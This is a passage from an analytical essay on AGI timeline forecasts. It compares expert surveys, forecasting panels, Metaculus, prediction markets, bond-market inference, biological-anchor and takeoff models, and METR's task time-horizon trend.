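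Adamczewski defends pooling against the objection that 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible answers. He argues that the published dates are already compromises of this kind, since they combine answers from people who gave dates with answers from people who gave probabilities. He also thinks that readers who get two numbers will pick the one they like. He checked 20 of the papers that cite the survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

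He is right about the selective quoting. But pooling the answers makes sense only if respondents thought the two questions were about the same event, and some may have taken "full automation of labor" (FAOL) to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers.

### The dates since 2012

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 with a short questionnaire about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave even odds that such machines would exist by some year between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, with 352 respondents. Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, which used a definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI)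 that is easier to meet.

| Survey | Target | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| | FAOL | 2136 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| | FAOL | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
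| | FAOL | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3, and another 13 years earlier in the next 16 months, which included ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over those 16 months, AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two publication venues to six and from 738 respondents to 2,778. The different mix of respondents doesn't seem to explain the drop, because researchers from the four new venues held much the same views as those from the original two, and the change was statistically significant among people who had answered the question in the same form.

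Answers about narrower abilities moved differently. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, in 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates came forward by only one year on average. Eighteen of those tasks had also been in the 2016 survey, and for 15 of them the 2023 respondents gave a later date than the 2016 respondents had, even though they expected machines to be able to do everything sooner. This looks more like a change of mood after ChatGPT than a reasoned position, though people can consistently hold both views if they expect general systems to improve suddenly at many tasks at once.

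In 2023, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Still, respondents took seriously an argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

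AI Impacts has since released its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Its respondents answered before AI won gold at the mathematical olympiad or solved any famous open problem, so even these results are old for this subject. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People with very different timelines can share this policy preference. It still affects how to interpret forecast dates, because respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume no major disruption to science, and a deliberate halt might count as one.

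### Why 2047 and 2116

If machines can do every task that workers do, they can do every job. HLMI should therefore arrive no earlier than FAOL, but in all three surveys with published dates, researchers put it more than 60 years earlier. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objected that the two answers make no sense together, and stressed that "every task" includes physical ones. A reader of his post pointed out that no individual had contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. But the surveys assigned the questions at random, and the samples are too large for chance to explain a gap of 69 years. The same people would presumably have answered differently if asked the other question.

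Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. The survey's data allow a rough check on some of them.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so perhaps the FAOL respondents were allowing for wars and other disasters. By 2051, the HLMI curve is above 50% and the FAOL curve is at 20%. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to be so pessimistic that they saw at least a 60% chance (1 − 0.2/0.5) of a disaster big enough to prevent full automation within 28 years.

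Respondents' answers to an earlier question are evidence against another possible explanation, that "occupations" made people think of manual work and "tasks" didn't. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to name a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do. If they had seen manual work as the main obstacle, plumbers and electricians should have topped the list. Instead, the largest group of answers, 91 of them, was computer and mathematical jobs, which are similar to the respondents' own, followed by scientists, healthcare practitioners, managers, and people in the arts and media.

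That exercise is a likely cause of the later FAOL dates. The FAOL respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then had to think of the hardest job of all, and only then gave a date for every job. The HLMI respondents went straight to the general question. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a novelist has a concrete reason to give a late date. Misreading feasibility as adoption probably contributed too, since "full automation of labour" sounds like a description of an economy. Nobody has tried to separate these causes by asking the HLMI question after the same list of jobs.

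A third estimate from the same survey is closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating from that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This slightly favours the earlier date, but reaching human level in one area, such as translation, is much less than reaching it in every task.

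### Whether researchers have a settled belief

Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on this question "undefined or unstable". That seems right about the exact date. People with a worked-out timeline should give nearly the same answer however they are asked, but these respondents' answers changed when the researchers asked for probabilities instead of dates. The combined answers put even odds of HLMI 17 years away in one form of the question and 34 years away in the other. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate.

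The target that Zhang and colleagues used in 2019 is much easier to reach than AI Impacts' HLMI, but the date from their survey was within a year of the HLMI dates from 2016 and 2022. Most respondents probably overlooked the definition, took the question to be about "human-level AI", and gave whatever date they associated with that.

Even so, the answers are not random. Between 2022 and 2023, answers to the same form of the question shifted clearly, in the direction the year's events would suggest. The disagreement between respondents is also real, because it remains when everyone answers the same question. Of those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the most sceptical 15% said 4% or less and the most optimistic 15% said 75% or more. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. When 671 of them rated how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of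 HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

When the wording stays the same, a change from one survey to the next is better evidence of what the field thinks than the date in any single survey. The 2047 date is one of a wide range of answers that the same people could have given.

### Asking about methods instead of dates

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked researchers a question about AGI that didn't involve a date. According to the panel's report, 76% of the 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

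A researcher can think that larger versions of today's systems will fall short and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years. The 76% figure is therefore compatible with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, or even by 2030, though people often misquote it as a finding that AGI is far away.

The term "current approaches" is also ambiguous. In early 2025, companies had just begun training language models to reason at length before answering, which one respondent might have seen as more scaling and another as a new method. If AGI does come from a descendant of those models, it will be debatable whether the 76% were wrong. The result does show that most of the researchers who answered did not accept the view, then common at the leading companies, that the path to AGI was already known and mainly required more computing power.

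### The people who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) was sceptical, arguing that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% when more than 20,000 people were invited. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger, got 4%. This is a fair defence of the researchers' diligence, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the size of the bias depends on how much the people who didn't respond differ from those who did. Suppose respondents give HLMI by 2047 a 50% chance on average,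 and the 85% who didn't respond would have given it 25%. The average for everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 25%, or about 29%.

The better replies address whether nonrespondents differ from respondents. The invitation didn't mention risk. Of the people who opened the survey and looked at a question, only about 15% left without answering, and human extinction didn't come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In 2022, Grace also tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of organisations known for worrying about AI, and found no systematic effect on the response rate.

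AI Impacts also looked at the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for everyone else. This is good evidence that the survey's best-known result on risk wasn't due to worried researchers being more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence that the date forecasts are free of response bias, since people could be drawn to a survey on "the future of AI progress" by excitement rather than worry.

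Demographics provide the most useful check on whether uneven participation skewed the forecast dates. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part, so correcting for this would make the forecast date a little earlier. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited.

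These checks can't rule out that enthusiasts were keener to answer than sceptics of the same age, sex and background. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could say why. Only 12 used it, and two said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research. A separate problem is that the survey invited only people who had chosen to work on AI, which even a 100% response rate would not fix.

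### What a guess is good for

Some critics accept that the survey measures researchers' opinions properly but think those opinions are worthless, because nobody has a sound technical basis for predicting AI decades ahead. Grace concedes much of this. Her team describes the respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and she points out that their predictions vary so much that most must be fairly inaccurate.

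Others doubt that people unused to probabilities mean the numbers they write. In another study, respondents gave chances of extinction almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who thought the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would put 5%. That seems right for the extinction question, and it applies more strongly to the questions about dates, where the probabilities in dispute are mostly much larger.

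Her main defence is that a survey can be useful even if its forecasts are inaccurate. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it causing human extinction, and governments might reasonably have been reassured by that. The survey showed that this claim was false, whatever the true risk is. She adds that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway when they decide whether to regulate a technology, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses behind such decisions.

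The first argument also applies to dates, but the second applies only partly. In 2023 the median researcher who had to name a year gave HLMI a 10% chance within five years, so it would have been wrong to call that possibility a fantasy of company executives. This remains a fact about what researchers believed, even though the same survey put the solution of a Millennium Prize problem 27 years away and it took three. But a government deciding when to have its plans ready needs the guesses to be accurate as well as sincere.

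## Forecasting panels, superforecasters and prediction markets

AI Impacts paid the researchers in its 2023 survey $50 each, regardless of how much thought they gave their answers or how accurate those answers prove to be. People who run forecasting panels try to get better guesses. They ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, so that a change in the average can't just reflect a change in who replied. They ask for written reasons, which others can then criticize. They also score the forecasts and often pay for accuracy under a rule like the Brier score, though most AGI forecasts can't be scored yet.

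### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants forecast first alone and then in teams, over four months. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It could not score forecasts about 2100 in time to reward them, so on distant questions participants also predicted one another's answers, which FRI could check immediately.

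*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar and FRI, reports the final median forecasts. Participants estimated how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI existed. They also predicted when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

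| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, and the wider expert group included specialists in nuclear weapons and biology. Still, the gap at 2050 is large, and it remained after four months of argument in which the two groups barely moved towards each other. They disagreed on most of the tournament's subjects, and most strongly on AI.

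The written reasons suggest why. One team reported that its members with short timelines were projecting from the impressive models of the past year or two, while the others considered a longer history that included about 75 years of optimistic predictions. Both sides had heard the other's case by then, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain much of the gap. They had no result that would show which approach was better. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

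Superforecasters were also sensitive to wording, much like the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. In the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but in a survey soon afterward, the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The later survey defined AGI more strictly, as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely or to transform the world about as much. It also offered no reward for accuracy. A superforecaster could consistently give both answers if they thought Bostrom would be easily impressed, but the experts' figure also fell, from 45.5% by 2050 to 25% by 2070.

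### A standing panel

A tournament can't show how its participants react to news after it ends, so FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP runs a new survey every month, and FRI plans to continue it through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work at five leading AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the American public answer the same questions. The superforecasters either finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or did very well on a public forecasting site.

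The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote 460,000 words explaining their answers. They disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups, so field of work explained little of the disagreement.

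Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between panelists and how much from each panelist's own uncertainty. The total variation is the spread in outcomes that results from repeatedly picking a panelist at random and drawing an outcome from that panelist's probability distribution. Across the questions that allowed the calculation, disagreement accounted for 51% of this variation and individual uncertainty for 49%. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore remove only about half of it.

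### What "23%" meant

The panel's best-known early result concerned three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario, and a 28% chance that it would most closely match a "slow" one.

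FRI had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario when they looked back in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was. A critic pointed out that a predicted share of the vote differs from a chance of winning, since a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. FRI agreed to change the report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

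The correction matters because an expected vote share of 23% for the rapid scenario is compatible with almost any view of rapid progress short of thinking it more likely than not. An expert who is sure that the panel will split 23 to 77 gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning a majority. Another expert might think there's a 20% chance that progress is so obviously rapid that 95% of panelists say so, and an 80% chance that only 5% do. Their expected vote share is also 23% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%). The chance that at least half the panel chooses "rapid" could be as high as 46% (0.23/0.5), since any higher chance would push the average vote share above 23%.

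The average is still useful for comparing groups or tracking change, as long as people keep interpreting the question the same way, but it isn't a credence.

### AGI by vote

In Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), FRI avoided this problem by asking panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. Panelists then gave a year for this, assuming it happens.

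The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. A model that a company keeps to itself therefore doesn't count, however capable it is, and neither does one that falls short in a single occupation. A footnote in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a different version, in which AI must beat top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher standard of performance but doesn't require AI to meet it in every occupation.

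The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. The experts' median year, assuming the panel does agree by then, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

These numbers are easy to misquote because 2050 is a conditional median. The unconditional chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which is around 2057 assuming a straight line between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are rough, since they combine the medians of two separate questions. FRI's heading for the result mentions 2050 without the condition.

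In the spring of 2026, FRI also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. The question used a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by how much they changed society. Credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level in the first survey and "technology of the century" in the second.

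Some participants changed their forecasts by much more than the average shift of 0.2 or 0.4, which a one-off survey could not have shown. Over nine months in which all of them could see the same progress, about 15% raised their forecast by more than a full point and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but in Wave 8 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, on METR's measure of task length, by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The people and definitions had changed since the tournament, so this isn't a clean comparison, but four years of watching AI seem to have closed a gap that four months of argument had not. Superforecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress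 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they were among those who had most underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

### Metaculus

LEAP's organisers choose who takes part. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can enter a probability distribution and revise it at any time. The site combines the entries, giving recent ones more weight, and scores forecasters with points when a question resolves. Most questions involve no money.

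Metaculus has two main AGI questions, both from 2020. Anthony (2020) wrote the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It requires one system that passes a Turing test, solves Winograd schemas, does well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learns to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Under the rules that Metaculus (2023) published, a system's developers can resolve the question by credibly stating that their system qualifies. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote on it.

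Matthew Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has more demanding criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test involving text, images and audio, average at least 90% on a wide-ranging exam, and solve hard programming problems. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car when given suitable robot parts and written instructions.

A system that could do every office job in the world but failed the Ferrari task would not resolve this question. The Turing tests are also a problem, because a judge might identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its maker forbids, which has little to do with intelligence. On the other hand, a system could meet all the criteria and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Neither date is directly comparable to LEAP's, because the forecasts are of different things.

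In 2020 Metaculus forecasters put general AI about fifty years away, according to the news site TechBullion. By the end of October 2022 their median was 2040, and three years later it was mid-2033, with a range from 2028 to 2045. A mid-March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, gives September 2032, based on about 1,800 forecasters. But the forecast for weakly general AI moved later, from 2026 in February 2025 to October 2027 by that autumn.

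The Metaculus forecast responds to news much faster than any survey can, but its forecasters chose to take part, and the question stays open until 2199. Forecasters also read one another's forecasts. One team in the persuasion tournament argued for deferring somewhat to the Metaculus date, so its own forecast was partly based on that date.

### Betting on AGI

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, forecasters trade for money rather than points. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents suggests that traders give it about a 40% chance. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. TechBullion reported that Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, as of January 2026, while Polymarket's price for AGI by 2027 was 9%. The two prices don't conflict, because the deadlines are different.

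Long waits for a payout distort prediction market prices. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived is worth only 0.5/1.04¹⁰, or about 34 cents, to that trader. For unlikely events, prices tend to be too high instead. If a two-year contract costs 9 cents and a sceptic thinks the chance is 2%, she can bet against it by paying 91 cents for an expected return of 98 cents. That is about 3.8% a year, less than the 4% she could earn without the risk, so she may well not bet. Some exchanges now pay interest on open bets, which reduces these distortions.

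Thin trading is another weakness. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of Barnett's Metaculus question. It had attracted about 23 traders and pointed to 2036, compared with 2032 on Metaculus. Part of the gap arises because Manifold shows an average year and Metaculus a median, and a long tail of late dates pulls an average up. But even Manifold's main AGI market, *AGI When?*, which has some 1,100 traders and depends on a demanding Turing test, is erratic. Its forecast moved from 2038 in March 2026 to 2046 in May, though nothing that happened in AI that spring was a good reason to add eight years.

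Question wording adds further noise. *Forecasting AGI* describes another set of Manifold markets, one for each year, that will pay out if AI can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. This criterion is closer to what most people mean by AGI than the ability to assemble a model Ferrari, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion. Averaging across platforms can limit the effect of such quirks. The AI Futures Project cited a combination of Metaculus and Manifold questions that, in December 2025, gave even odds of AGI by 2030. In late May 2026, a similar aggregate that also included Kalshi had a median of 2031 and an 80% range from 2027 to 2043.

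### What interest rates might reveal

People who bet on AGI may gain little from being right, because the winnings will hardly matter if it makes everyone rich and nobody will be alive to collect them if it kills everyone. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to infer investors' beliefs from the far larger market for government bonds.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either group will lend only at a higher interest rate. In a standard economic model, the real rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

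r = ρ + m + θg

where ρ is impatience, m is the yearly risk of death from a catastrophe, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Take ρ as 1% and θ as 1. With ordinary growth of 2% and no catastrophe, the real rate is 3%. If AI were about to raise growth to 10%, it would be 11%. If growth stayed at 2% but AI brought an 8% yearly risk of killing everyone, it would also be 11%. An observer therefore doesn't need to know whether investors expect AGI to go well.

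When Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish wrote, long-term inflation-protected US bonds yielded less than 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years, and that anyone who disagreed could bet on rising rates.

Critics have disputed almost every step of this argument. Investors who expect AGI soon may be too few, or have too little money, to move a market this large, and a bet on rates can lose money for years before it pays. Expectations of AGI could even lower rates if people save more, either because they fear for their jobs or because they think wealth held when AGI arrives will buy far more afterwards. A rise in rates would be hard to interpret because government borrowing can also cause one.

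The formula also gives a weak signal when investors are unsure. If they see a 10% chance of 10% growth and a 90% chance of the usual 2%, the short-run rate rises by only about 0.8 points, which other influences could easily hide. Low rates in 2023 were therefore decent evidence that few large investors were confident of AGI soon, but much weaker evidence about whether investors gave it a one-in-ten chance, and no direct evidence about whether they were right. Spending on AI gives a different impression. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value, because investors stand to lose their money. However, a data centre can pay for itself without AGI.

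### Small teams

Some of the shortest timelines come from small groups of successful forecasters who follow AI closely. In 2022, one such group, Samotsvety, estimated a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. By January 2023, it gave about a 30% chance by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a very able human with experts on call. In October 2022, the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030.

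ChatGPT's release and the different targets explain some of this thirtyfold gap. Who took part probably also matters. Samotsvety (2023) warned that members who thought AI important might have been more inclined to join. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes the same point, and adds that forecasters in all these groups earned their reputations by predicting near-term current events, a skill that may not carry over to something as distant and new as AGI. An outsider therefore can't use a good track record to decide which of the two groups to believe.

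In November 2026 Sentinel, a forecasting team that watches for global catastrophes and shares members with Samotsvety, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). The change cut the expected wait by more than half. It came in the same month as METR's report on Anthropic and the updates by Patel and the AI Futures Project. LEAP's panelists had given their median of 2050 six months before METR's report, and before most of the year's famous mathematical proofs.

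## How dates for AGI are derived from compute and capability trends

A panelist can give a date for AGI without being able to say exactly where it came from. A trend model makes the steps explicit. It takes something that has grown at a fairly steady rate, such as the computing power used to train AI, and sets a level at which AGI, or something close to it, should arrive. The wait is then

time left = log₂(level needed ÷ level today) × doubling time

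To derive a date for AGI from a trend in compute or capability, forecasters estimate today's level, the level AGI needs and how fast the quantity doubles. If it has to grow eightfold and doubles every year, the wait is three years. Forecasters can often measure today's level and the past doubling time, but the level needed is always a judgement because nobody has yet seen AGI. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that models based on computing power mostly gave dates in the 2030s.

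### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated the best-known model of this kind in 2020. It forecast when transformative AI would arrive by tracking how many calculations a developer could afford for one training run.

Cotra estimated the amount of computation needed from six biological anchors and divided her credence among them. The lowest was the computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain does something like 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a person reaches the age of 30 in about 10⁹ seconds, which gives roughly 10²⁴ calculations. The highest was the computation done over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ calculations, counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. For most of the four anchors in between, she estimated how much training an artificial network about as powerful as a brain would need.

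She then projected how much computing developers could afford. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and the amount required to halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling. Her median date was about 2050.

A simplified version assumes that the requirement is 10³⁴ calculations using 2020 algorithms. GPT-3, released that year, took about 3 × 10²³, which leaves 35 doublings. If cheaper hardware provides 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms another 0.4 and higher spending 0.5, the requirement is met after 27 years, in 2047. Making the requirement a thousand times larger or smaller moves the date by nearly eight years, and Cotra's anchors span a factor of 10¹⁷.

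The least accurate input turned out to be the pace of algorithmic progress. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, algorithmic progress adds 1.5 doublings a year instead of 0.4, and the simplified version gives about 2035 instead of 2047. The smallest anchor was also too low, since training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, some twenty times the figure for a person growing up, and GPT-4 wasn't transformative. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI that was merely good at research might be transformative and would need less training.

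The relevance of brains was an assumption, unlike hardware prices, which were measured. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption in 2021, pointing out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected machines to match the brain by about 2010.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a fixed rate however good AI becomes. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 in which AI helps to improve algorithms. It uses effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company that doubles its chips and finds a method that needs a third as many calculations has raised its effective compute sixfold. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, including research on algorithms and chips, so effective compute grows faster.

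Suppose AGI is 12 doublings away and human researchers achieve two a year, so that reaching it would take six years. If AI raises the pace to 1.5 times the original rate after the fourth doubling and to three times after the eighth, the total falls to four years (2 + 1.33 + 0.67). If it raises the pace to only 1.25 and 1.5 times, the total is nearly five years. Davidson's median estimate was that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, with a one-in-four chance of less than a year.

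Economists can estimate from past data how many times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort. If the number is above one, software progress can keep accelerating without more chips, but if it is below one, the acceleration fades unless hardware keeps growing. Estimates for past software fall on both sides of one. Davidson also had to assume how the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute, which nobody had measured.

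Making AI researchers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power for experiments. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that if AI makes these researchers 1.6 times as productive, overall progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the speed of progress.

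### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasts based on computing power still require a guess about what AI will be able to do with it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed tracking ability directly. Its chart has been widely influential. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* said the chart was how many people first encountered the case that AI will be a big deal.

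METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve for the probability p of success on a task that takes people time t:

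log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The number α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, Todd gives a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. A curve through those two points predicts about 26% success on 100-hour tasks and 91% on ten-minute ones.

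A horizon of 14 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 14 hours; the AI usually works several times faster. Its chance of success can vary widely between tasks near the horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks close to that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time-horizon measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for forecasting. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's task set from 170 tasks to 228. In the new set, 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The update also raised the earlier time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

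### From 16 hours to a work-year

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of around 16 hours. METR called its measurements above that length unreliable. A full-time work-year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it.

| Doubling time | Basis | Wait | Horizon reaches a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
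| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 1.7 years | Late 2027 |
| 105 days | Between METR's two recent trends | 2.0 years | Spring 2028 |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 2.5 years | Autumn 2028 |
| Seven months | METR's original trend from 2019 | 4.1 years | Spring 2030 |

Requiring 80% success makes these dates later. For Opus 4.6, the gap between one hour and 14 hours is 3.8 doublings, which adds 13 months if the doubling time is 105 days and more than two years if it is seven months.

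The forecast date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by only four months at a doubling time of 105 days. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates of recent horizons fell by up to 20%, which shifts the date by about one month.

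Forecasters therefore mostly disagree about which stretch of the past to extrapolate. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave most weight to the slower long-run trend and guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess felt "much too conservative" (Cotra, 2026). She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

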